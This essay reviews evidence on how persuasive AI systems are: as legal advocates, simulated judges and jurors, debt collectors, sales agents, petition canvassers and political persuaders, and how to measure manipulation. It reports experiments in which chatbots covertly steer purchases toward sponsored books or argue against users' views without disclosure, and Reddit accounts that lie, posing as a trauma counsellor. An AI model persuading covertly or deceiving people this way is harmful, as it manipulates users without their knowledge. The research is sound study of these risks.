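Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that law professors preferred AI answers to students' questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, add that the professors rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one colleague's answers. This is good evidence that models can explain contract law, but not that they can argue a case. An explanation for a student should be balanced, whereas a lawyer writing a brief has to argue for one side against an opponent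 who will attack the brief's weakest paragraph.

*BriefMe* (2025) comes closer to advocacy, with tasks such as summarising and completing the arguments in briefs. A language model did much of the scoring. In a small check on the summaries, reviewers rated the quality of the scoring itself. They gave the model's ratings an average of 4.6 out of 5, and individual human experts' ratings between 2.4 and 4.2.

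*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a very different result. Language models took the written test for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both the examining committee and GPT-4o marked their work. The two gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic, and it missed many weaknesses that the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, but an assessor should still check any AI judge against practising lawyers on legal substance before relying on its marks.

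None of these studies had judges decide a case after reading either an AI brief or a lawyer's brief for the same client. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) accepts that AI can produce well-researched and logically organised briefs, but he thinks experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategy and persuasion. As an appellate lawyer, he is offering an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

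### Answering a judge

In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky described testing Claude Opus 4 on Williams v. Reed, a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. He gave the model the briefs, the main precedents and a few tips on oral advocacy, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He turned the answers into speech with an AI voice and spliced them into the court's recording.

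He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Claude gave clear, responsive answers, knew the record thoroughly, and made some arguments he hadn't thought of. It misunderstood a few questions, as human lawyers sometimes do.

The experiment drew several objections. Above the Law noted that Unikowsky had won the case, so Claude was arguing the side the court found stronger. An article in the Australian magazine LSJ argued that Unikowsky overestimated AI, and raised concerns about legitimacy, trust and the value of human presence in court. Those concerns are mostly about whether courts should accept an AI advocate rather than how well Claude answered.

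A more serious problem is that the justices were responding to Unikowsky's answers, not Claude's. In a real hearing, each question depends partly on the previous answer, and a justice who hears a weak answer will keep pressing, but Claude never had to defend what it had just said. Unikowsky also left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, and tidied the transcript and the audio.

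Claude also had the help of briefs that lawyers had already written, and it may have been trained on the transcript of the real hearing, which had been public for months. Unikowsky alone judged the result, and he knew which answers were Claude's. A single case judged by the person who ran the test can show that a model is capable of good answers, but not how often it would give them or which lawyers it would beat.

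Ho and Martin repeated the experiment with TikTok v. Garland, a case from the federal appeals court in Washington. When asked about an important precedent, the model immediately gave arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. They also quote Justice Elena Kagan's praise for Claude's "exceptional job", but she was talking about its analysis of another case, Smith v. Arizona, not oral argument.

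### Knowing what not to say

To show how quickly Claude could come up with arguments, Unikowsky asked it for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment supported his case. That amendment ended Prohibition and had nothing to do with the case, so Claude was reluctant to answer, but it gave three arguments when he insisted. He thought they were clearly better than anything a human lawyer could produce on the spot.

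Unikowsky reasons that a system far better than people at hard questions should also be better at easy ones, just as a computer that can multiply 100-digit numbers can multiply two-digit ones. The analogy works only if easy and hard questions require the same ability. Inventing three arguments from an irrelevant amendment is difficult for people, but a good advocate would probably tell the judge the amendment doesn't apply. Claude's first response was close to that, but it backed down when pressed.

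The TikTok replay exposed a similar weakness. One question misstated an earlier Supreme Court decision, and the model accepted the false premise and reasoned from it. An advocate who does this in court may concede a point of law that her client needs.

Models persuaded members of the public in conversation by making dozens of factual claims, many more than people made, but the same approach could be a handicap in court. A judge who receives twelve arguments may pick the worst one and spend the hearing on it. An easy test would be to have judges hear the same case argued with three points or with twelve, but I know of no such comparison between AI and human advocates.

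### Simulated justices

Lawyers rehearse for hearings in moot courts, where colleagues or former judges act as the judges. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could fill that role, using transcripts of 62 cases that the Supreme Court heard in the first half of 2024. The model received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write what that justice would say.

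The researchers used 20 measures instead of checking whether simulated questions matched the real ones, because a question can be good without matching. Four measures assessed realism. One recorded whether people preferred the real or simulated remarks, and three tested how the simulated justice reacted to outrageous behaviour. The other 16 assessed usefulness for training, including the legal issues raised, the variety and tone of the questions, and whether the justice caught each of ten kinds of flawed argument.

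Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the legal issues in the real hearings. When a question had to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered 41 percent. Both figures are inflated because each simulator had 27 tries at responding to each opening statement, three for each of the nine justices. The model that graded coverage, gpt-oss-120b, was also the simulator that scored highest on it.

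People often found the simulated questions realistic, though none of those judging had argued before an appeals court. Four simulators had higher win rates than the justices' real remarks, partly because real justices spend some of their turns on procedure. The best simulators caught over 80 percent of the flaws in seven of the ten categories, but all of them had trouble with misleading numbers and samples.

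The simulators usually failed to object when an advocate misbehaved. Even the best challenged breaches of courtroom decorum less than 40 percent of the time. When the advocate began arguing for the other side, they objected less than 10 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to.

The simulated questions were also less varied than real ones. In a later summary in *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues say the simulators almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices often use to find out how far an argument goes. That may be slightly too strong, since some did appear in one of the paper's three classifications.

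The study tested models as judges, not as advocates, but it matters for anyone who wants to use simulated judges as a cheap way to score an AI advocate. A simulated judge that fails to detect a lawyer changing sides will miss some of the worst mistakes an advocate can make.

Some lawyers already rehearse with AI. Neal Katyal, who argued against the president's tariffs in the Supreme Court, said a system called Harvey had predicted one of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's questions almost word for word. The legal scholar Josh Blackman replied that many of its predictions matched the real questions only in topic. One close match is weak evidence unless we know how many questions the system produced, since a list of several hundred is likely to contain a few good guesses.

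### Examining witnesses

Hardly anyone has tested how well AI systems cross-examine people. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) simulated trials from the materials of real Chinese cases. Experts compared the simulated judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer with recordings of the real ones on 30 aspects, including how they examined the evidence. But models played all the participants, so the simulated lawyers never questioned a human with something to hide.

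A model might be good at cross-examination. Much of the work is confronting witnesses with their earlier statements, and a model can search a thousand pages of statements very quickly. But it might also ask one question too many, or fail to notice that a frightened witness has won the jury's sympathy and that it should stop questioning.

### Persuading a jury

Before opening statements, American lawyers can reject some potential jurors, and some lawyers pay consultants to predict who will be hostile. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy and Carlson, 2026) compared professional consultants with two standard statistical methods, using the same questionnaires from mock jurors in a wrongful-dismissal case. The statistical methods predicted the jurors' leanings significantly better. The comparison with professionals is direct, but it tested only prediction from questionnaires,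 and no one had to address the jurors.

Most research on AI speeches to a court has used a model as the audience. Siedler (2026), in *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation*, ran more than 7,000 simulated trials. Teams of AI advocates with assigned personality traits, such as "charismatic", "folksy" or "quantitative", argued for the prosecution or the defence. An AI judge read summaries of their arguments and gave a verdict. Teams with a mix of traits did better than uniform teams, and the quantitative and charismatic traits did especially well.

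The 7,000 trials covered only ten invented cases, so they contain much less information than 7,000 separate cases would. In each experiment the same model played the advocates and the judge, so it may have favoured arguments that resembled its own writing, as Siedler acknowledges. The judge also had to answer "guilty" or "not guilty" even in disputes about an eviction or a breach of contract, where no court would return such a verdict.

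When Siedler reran identical cases, 23 percent of the verdicts changed with one round of argument and 8 percent with three. This greater consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were better, since a judge who always convicts is also perfectly consistent. Whether the charismatic team would also persuade people remains untested. Testing that would require showing people its speeches, which Siedler leaves to future work.

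People and models can respond differently to the same kind of argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about science and technology. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had less room to improve because they started with much higher accuracy, but their reactions would have been a poor guide to people's.

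That experiment also shows why an advocacy test needs an opponent. People who heard only a single AI argue for one answer did not become more accurate. An unopposed system could do well just because nobody pointed out what it had left out.

Simulated jurors reproduce some human patterns. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that they stuck to early impressions, and that a defendant's emotional statement could help or harm him. But the simulation left out full cross-examination, facial expressions and body language, and simulated jurors who show similar general patterns to human jurors could still reach a different verdict in a particular case.

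In an October 2025 mock trial at the University of North Carolina, law students argued a fictional robbery case before a jury of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which received the testimony as text. UNC School of Law reports that all three voted to acquit because the prosecution hadn't proved that the 17-year-old defendant shared his co-defendant's intent. In the real case that inspired the trial, a judge convicted the defendant and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

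The models may have applied the standard of proof more carefully than the judge. They may instead have missed something the judge saw in the witnesses, or the students may have argued a slightly different case. A group of human jurors watching the same trial would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. At the panel afterwards, the law professor Eisha Jain objected that AI jurors lack life experience and would never ask why the case was a criminal matter at all. An advocate who relies on a jury's sense of injustice could lose before AI jurors but win before human ones.

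### What courts allow

In November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed a lawyer, Tom Applewhite, using AI to answer her questions at a hearing in an employment case in Illinois. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he typed each question into his phone and read out most of the reply. He carried on after she told him to argue the case himself. Some pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官* (伊文, 2026), a report in China's Global Times.

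In an order on 30 November, Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She saw no sign that he had checked whether the answers were accurate or served his client. She didn't punish him, but she changed her courtroom's guidelines to forbid lawyers and people who represent themselves from using AI while presenting arguments at a hearing or trial (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). Applewhite said that he had used AI responsibly.

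The order sets out a lawyer's duties and doesn't measure an AI system's skill. A lawyer who read out excellent AI-generated answers would still break the rule. The hearing is weak evidence even about the quality of the AI's arguments, because the judge heard them from a man who paused to type on his phone.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published a similar mixture of claims in *Bar Conference 2026* (2026). In it, the commercial barrister Alexander Brown writes that AI is getting very good at paperwork but can't stand up in court or cross-examine a witness who has just changed his story. He also quotes the Bar's chair, Kirsty Brimelow, who called the skills of great barristers "undeniably human". Brown's opinion is worth having because he teaches advocacy and uses AI in his own practice, but he doesn't describe a test, and barristers have an obvious interest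 in the answer.

Rules like Rosenstengel's could reserve the job for humans even if AI became better at it. They also make evidence from real hearings scarce, so assessors will mostly have to rely on mock ones. Unikowsky would like courts to start by letting people without lawyers use AI. For them, the relevant comparison is how well they argue without AI, which is a much lower standard than a Supreme Court advocate's performance.

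### A fair courtroom test

A fair test needs new cases that either side could win. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses legal questions on which experts are likely to disagree, and a mock trial could do the same. The assessor could write twenty injury claims, show the files to practising judges, and keep the ones on which the judges disagree. The assessor would then run each case several times, with the AI and human lawyers taking turns arguing each side against opponents of similar experience.

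The human lawyers should be practising advocates with paid time to prepare, and they should receive the same file as the AI. The test would also benefit from a group of lawyers who prepare with AI and a group of people without legal training who speak for themselves.

Blinding is difficult because a synthetic voice or a very fast answer gives the AI away. One solution is to have an actor address the court with words fed through an earpiece, sometimes by a lawyer and sometimes by the AI. The lawyer and the AI would both watch the courtroom by video. Afterwards the judges and jurors would guess which one had supplied the words, so the assessor could check whether the blinding worked.

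Using an actor takes away a good advocate's own voice and timing, which may be part of what her clients pay for. Some hearings should therefore run without the actor, with the lawyer speaking in person and the AI using its own voice. If the lawyers do much better in these hearings than in those with the actor, their advantage comes from delivery or from how the audience feels about machines.

Each task needs its own score:

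| Task | What happens in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | Judges read one brief from each side without knowing who wrote it | How they would rule, and how many citations are false or misleading |
| Answering a judge | A practising judge interrupts at will and asks follow-up questions, including one with a false premise | Blinded judges' ratings, and whether the advocate corrects the premise |
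| Examining a witness | An actor has a private account containing a contradiction and some facts that would hurt the advocate's side | Helpful facts brought out, harmful facts let in, and the change in how far jurors believe the witness |
| Addressing a jury | Mock jurors watch the trial and then deliberate | Verdicts before and after deliberation |
| Choosing what not to say | The file contains tempting arguments that experienced advocates have marked in advance as damaging | How many of them the advocate uses |

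The witness should be free to improvise within the private account, because a witness with a fixed script can't change his story under pressure. The judge also needs to be free to improvise, so that he or she can follow a poor answer with a harder question.

A trial of this kind needs many hearings. For yes-or-no verdicts that split about evenly, the variance is 0.25, so by the rule of thumb for persuasion trials, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.1², or 400, independent jurors per group. Jurors who watch the same hearing aren't independent, so if ten watch each one and give their verdicts separately, and the hearing accounts for a tenth of the variance, the assessor needs about 760 jurors and 76 hearings per group.

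With 19 hearings per group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points. Most assessors may not be able to afford a larger study, but one of this size would still provide much better evidence than one lawyer's replay of his own case. The narrower exercises are cheaper. An hour of cross-examination with an actor would test the task that currently has the least evidence, without requiring a full trial.

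## Testing influence outside paid text studies

People in a persuasion study have agreed to talk and are usually paid for it, unlike the people a charity's fundraiser telephones. They may hang up, saying yes may cost them £10 a month, and if the call annoys them they may cancel a donation they already make. Any of these could reverse the result of a paid study.

Refusals are the easiest to allow for:

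average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk

Suppose an AI canvasser moves the people it talks to by 12 points, and a human canvasser moves them by 8. If 2 percent of voters will talk to the AI and 10 percent to the human, the average effect across everyone approached is 0.24 points for the AI and 0.8 for the human. The AI has less effect overall, even though it is more persuasive in conversation. A field trial should therefore assign people at random before anyone contacts them and include everyone approached in the results, just as a negotiation trial counts failed talks as zero. People who are willing to talk to a machine may also be unusually easy to persuade, so comparing only those who talked could mislead.

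Asking people how they would react is cheaper than running a field test. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them to try to change their minds. But people may not know how they would react to real contact.

### Debt collection by telephone

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares human and AI callers chasing missed payments for a Chinese online lender, a setting that involves refusals, real money and repeated contact. The AI callers were the versions used in 2021 and 2022, which had little in common with current voice models. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted what the borrower said into one of seven categories, and replied from a script. For example, a borrower who claimed to be too busy was told that paying online takes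 only a few minutes.

If a borrower still owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less, the lender left the debt with the AI callers, in most cases permanently. It assigned larger debts to human callers within six days of the missed payment. Someone who owes 295 yuan is much like someone who owes 305, so a jump in repayments at the threshold is probably due to the difference in callers. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked that five characteristics of the loans and borrowers didn't also jump at 300 yuan.

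The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it randomly selected a tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Human callers handled half of them from the start, while AI callers handled the other half until day 5, when human callers took over.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount. Later payments count for slightly less.

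| Days after the payment was due | Debts near 300 yuan, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI until day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | | 12 |
| 10 | | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The results for small debts compare two ways of running a collections department, rather than persuasive skill alone. Human callers rang two to four times as often during the first 25 days. After day 5, they were also more likely to ring the borrower's relatives and colleagues, which puts a different kind of pressure on people.

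The randomised experiment gives a cleaner comparison on the first day, when neither kind of caller rang relatives much. Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered and adjusted for the time of day. Borrowers who spoke to an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who spoke to a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. This difference explains part of the gap in promises but doesn't affect the gap in payments.

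Borrowers who had promised a human that they would pay were also 20 percentage points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who had promised an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. But the AI's conversations were about half a minute shorter, so it may instead have been bad at dealing with excuses. Having some human callers read out the AI's script would help to separate these explanations. If borrowers kept their promises to those callers, the problem would be that the AI is a machine, rather than what it says.

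People didn't avoid the AI by hanging up. Its calls were about as likely as human ones to end within ten seconds.

Four days of AI calls also apparently made borrowers a little less cooperative about later payments over the following year. Among borrowers whom only humans had called, 60 percent missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those who had first heard from an AI, and the gap was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment.

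Choi and colleagues checked whether any poor start would cause lasting harm. When the first call came at a weekend or from inexperienced staff, collections were 1 to 1.5 points lower on the first day, but the shortfall disappeared within days. This suggests that contact from an AI is especially harmful. However, even the inexperienced staff collected far more than the AI did, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done as much lasting harm.

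The shortfall also depended on the AI's version. Improvements between August and October 2021 raised the amount it collected in the first five days by 3 points, a quarter of the average shortfall on day 5. The experiments are strong evidence that scripted AI callers were worse than people at getting borrowers to pay, but weak evidence about a voice agent built on a 2026 language model.

### Disclosure, sales and newer voice agents

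By contrast, Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 that AI callers offering loan renewals sold as many as proficient human workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When the AI callers disclosed at the start that they were AI, purchases fell by about 80 percent, and customers thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Debt collectors ask people for money they don't want to give, but these customers, as Choi and colleagues point out, were deciding whether to accept an attractive offer, and they answered within about a minute.

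Luo and colleagues' result is now mainly of historical interest, though it is often given as a reason to expect people to reject an AI persuader that discloses it is an AI. In the recent chatbot experiment with labels, disclosure made little difference, and Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI. But the participants in these studies had signed up for a conversation, while Luo and colleagues' customers could end the call. Disclosure could still drive people away at the start of a call, even if it has no effect on those who stay.

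In a newer study of sales by typed chat, *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent that his company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, software randomly assigned visitors to the usual human chat, Javo, another AI agent or no chat. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26 percent bought something or made a booking or enquiry, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with human staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8 percent as much as one with staff.

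The apparent parity, even with disclosure, is only among visitors who chatted. Javo greeted people after 25 seconds on a product page, while the human staff used each site's ordinary chat window. The two may therefore have attracted different kinds of customer, and random assignment doesn't correct for that. It would be better to compare sales per visitor, including visitors who ignored the chat.

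Another reason for caution is that the company that sells Javo ran the study. The reported 10 percent gain in revenue over having no agent also can't have been final, because the paper was online by 20 October 2026 but defines revenue as net of refunds up to 30 October. Shoppers on a website have also already shown some interest in buying, unlike a borrower who sees the lender's number and doesn't answer.

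Some of the newer work on voice concerns surveys. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites research from 2000 in which 24 percent of people abandoned an automated telephone survey, compared with 2 percent when a human asked the questions. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), Tirumala, Jain and colleagues argue that interviewers built on language models already do better than those older systems. They also report transcription errors, limited ability to detect emotion, and follow-up questions of uneven quality. Three of the four authors work for a company in this business, so the weaknesses they admit are more believable than their praise. Answering a survey takes only a few minutes, so even a very good AI interviewer might be poor at getting people to repay debts.

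Telesales may be easier for AI than most other persuasion by voice. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) notes that the calls follow a predictable order, from the opening through objections to an attempt to close the sale, so a system can learn from recordings.

It is therefore unclear whether the gap in debt collection persists. The lender's randomised experiment would be a good template for finding out. A new version should use a current voice model, have AI and human callers ring equally often, and track repayments for a year. Telling one group of borrowers at the start of the call that the caller is an AI would show whether Luo and colleagues' result still holds.

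### Getting people to act

Changing what people do is a different task from changing what they think, even when the action takes very little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI system that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

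The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. It also increased the average donation to the organisation by 8p in the experiment that measured donations.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, they compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Both correlations are very imprecise because there are so few data points. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.5 and the second with −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate link between attitudes and actions could easily exist.

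The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added the most, at 23.7 points.

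One explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Someone who has opposed nuclear weapons for years has little room to become more opposed, but she may never have got round to signing anything, and a seven-minute conversation can prompt her to do it. Someone who supports nuclear weapons may learn a lot, move from 20 to 40 on a scale of support for disarmament, and still not want to sign. The data fit this explanation, since attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation.

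This complicates the case that AI is more persuasive than humans. In the conversations about British policy, AI's lead seemed to come largely from supplying more facts, the approach that did worst at getting signatures. Human persuaders might therefore do relatively better when the aim is action. The £1 donation experiment is evidence against this, since Claude beat professional canvassers there. But Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, because such information had been effective at prompting action in earlier work. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether humans would have done better than AI at getting signatures.

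Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also warn that signing a petition takes little effort, and that persuading someone to get vaccinated or change their diet may be harder. An assessor who wants to predict whether AI can recruit volunteers should count how many people turn up to volunteer.

### Steering purchases

Chatbots can strongly influence which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books pick one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

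| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book (%) |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its aim | 40.7 |

The comparison with the neutral chatbot shows that the effect came from the model's persuasion and hardly at all from the chat format. The drop with labels wasn't statistically significant. Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the openly promotional but unlabelled chatbot reported noticing any bias, and fewer did when the model was told to be subtle. But subtlety also cut the models' effect by about half, from 41 points above the rate for blind choice to 21.

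Participants could then give up their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people picked but didn't make them noticeably keener to own it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a promotional chatbot.

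Most people have no firm opinion about a novel they haven't heard of, and a shopper who asks for a recommendation wants to be influenced. A chatbot can therefore double or triple the sales of one title at the expense of another even if it couldn't sell anything to someone who came in to browse. The experiment also had no human booksellers, who might steer customers just as well as the chatbot. It would test the social-skill gap if some participants chatted instead with a bookseller who earned commission on the same sponsored titles.

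### Eight weeks of covert argument

Political views seem much harder to shift covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

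Eight weeks of covert argument shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21. On a finer scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. If the three groups were about equal in size, the smaller estimate probably has a margin of error of at least 0.05 standard deviations, even after a good adjustment for people's initial views, so the true effect of the covert chatbot may be zero.

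The chatbot could make its covert arguments only when the subject came up, and people who use one for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy. The result therefore reflects both how persuasive the arguments were and how rarely the chatbot could make them. That combination is the right thing to measure when predicting what would happen if a company secretly slanted its assistant. It would help to know how the effect varied with how often the subject came up when judging the model's skill, though people who raise it often may also have firmer views.

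Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about assistants that people use for other purposes. It is less convincing as a response to Altman's worry about a slight influence on very many people at once, since a real effect of 1 point could still decide a close referendum. It also doesn't rule out larger effects on subjects where people ask a chatbot for advice because they are undecided, such as which book to read.

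### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive outside studies as it is in them, its influence should be visible by now. His main example is the 2026 US midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending but lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing towards the Republicans instead.

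He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that studies make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and read long messages from a source they are inclined to trust. Simon (2026) makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is much harder.

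The election results are weak evidence for this view. A video advertisement is a one-way message however it was made, so its failure is little evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The influence operations that OpenAI caught may have been clumsier than the ones it missed.

The evidence on refusals is better. According to Tadepalli, one campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass by text message reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. *Powers of Persuasion*, an August 2026 news feature in the journal Science, gives an even lower figure, which a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu attributes to Yale researchers without naming their study. The researchers placed Facebook advertisements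 offering people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9 percent) had at least two exchanges with the AI.

Neither figure has a human comparison. People ignore most advertisements and most campaign texts, and an offer of a dollar to chat with a politics student might have attracted just as few people. The figures show that reaching people is difficult, but not that AI is worse at it than a human campaigner using the same channel.

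AI persuasion may also be worthwhile, despite the refusals, because it is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. That would be a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

Another reply to Tadepalli is that few campaigns have used chatbots, the method that works in studies. Most of the AI spending he describes went on advertisements. The first trial to show AI beating expert persuaders in conversation appeared in June 2026, only five months before the election. Slow adoption could explain much of AI's lack of influence, but this explanation will become less plausible if the next elections show the same pattern.

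Linch thinks AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. He gives more weight to its apparently small effect on the world than to the experiments, but notes that experiments may not show everything a model can do. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile for changing minds.

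The two percentiles measure different things, and the secret accounts told lies that an approved experiment wouldn't allow, such as posing as a trauma counsellor. Still, the people they argued with were unpaid and had asked for an argument, so this is a case of AI persuasion working outside a paid study.

A chatbot could also affect an election without anyone being able to detect it. Suppose everyone who replied to the campaign's chatbot moved by 13 points, about as much as people moved in the British trial. With a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the average across all targeted voters would be only 0.22 points. By the rule of thumb for persuasion trials, detecting that would take about 131,000 voters per group, and polls that miss by four points could not show it. The lack of a visible swing is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't transformed elections, but almost no evidence about how persuasive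 AI is once a conversation starts.

A campaign can get around this by measuring the reply rate and the effect of the conversation separately. It randomly assigns voters to receive the same opening text from either a chatbot or a human volunteer, and compares how many reply. It then gives each person who replies, at random, either a persuasive conversation or one on a neutral topic, and surveys both groups a month later. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 256 people in each group. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the campaign would need to text about 30,000 voters for the chatbot's half of the trial, plus more to allow for people who ignore the survey.

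## Testing for manipulation without harming participants

An assessor measuring manipulation has to examine how a persuader changed people's minds, as well as how much, without leaving participants misled, distressed or poorer.

### What to count

False statements are the easiest form of manipulation to measure. The assessor lists the persuader's factual claims, checks each one and reports the share that are false. A hidden aim is also fairly easy to test for, because the assessor wrote the persuader's instructions and can ask participants afterwards what they think the aim was.

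To detect pressure and exploited emotion, assessors need a list of tactics to look for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, used eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their sources of information, and making them doubt their own perception. A language model read each reply and marked any of these tactics it found.

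The assessor can also measure regret by revealing what the persuader hid and asking participants whether they would still make the same choice. The researchers in the e-book experiment did this when they revealed which titles were sponsored. Some people may reverse a choice only because they resent being tricked, so it helps to give the same facts to a group who chose without a persuader.

Raters can disagree about whether a message is manipulative. Suppose a pension company's chatbot tells a 58-year-old man who keeps his savings in the bank, "Inflation could eat a fifth of that by the time you retire. Most of our customers your age have already moved their money, and this rate ends on Friday." All of this is true. One rater marks appeals to fear, conformity and urgency, while another marks nothing because the man would want to know about inflation and the deadline.

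Google DeepMind's definitions don't settle whether the message is manipulative. An appeal to fear counts as manipulation only if the speaker exaggerates or invents a danger, so the remark about inflation is probably acceptable. But the definition of false urgency includes emphasising a limited timeframe, and doesn't clearly exempt a real deadline. If the man had mentioned that he needs a new roof next year, and the chatbot had left out a charge for early withdrawal, many more people would call the same message manipulative. Raters therefore need the whole conversation and the relevant facts.

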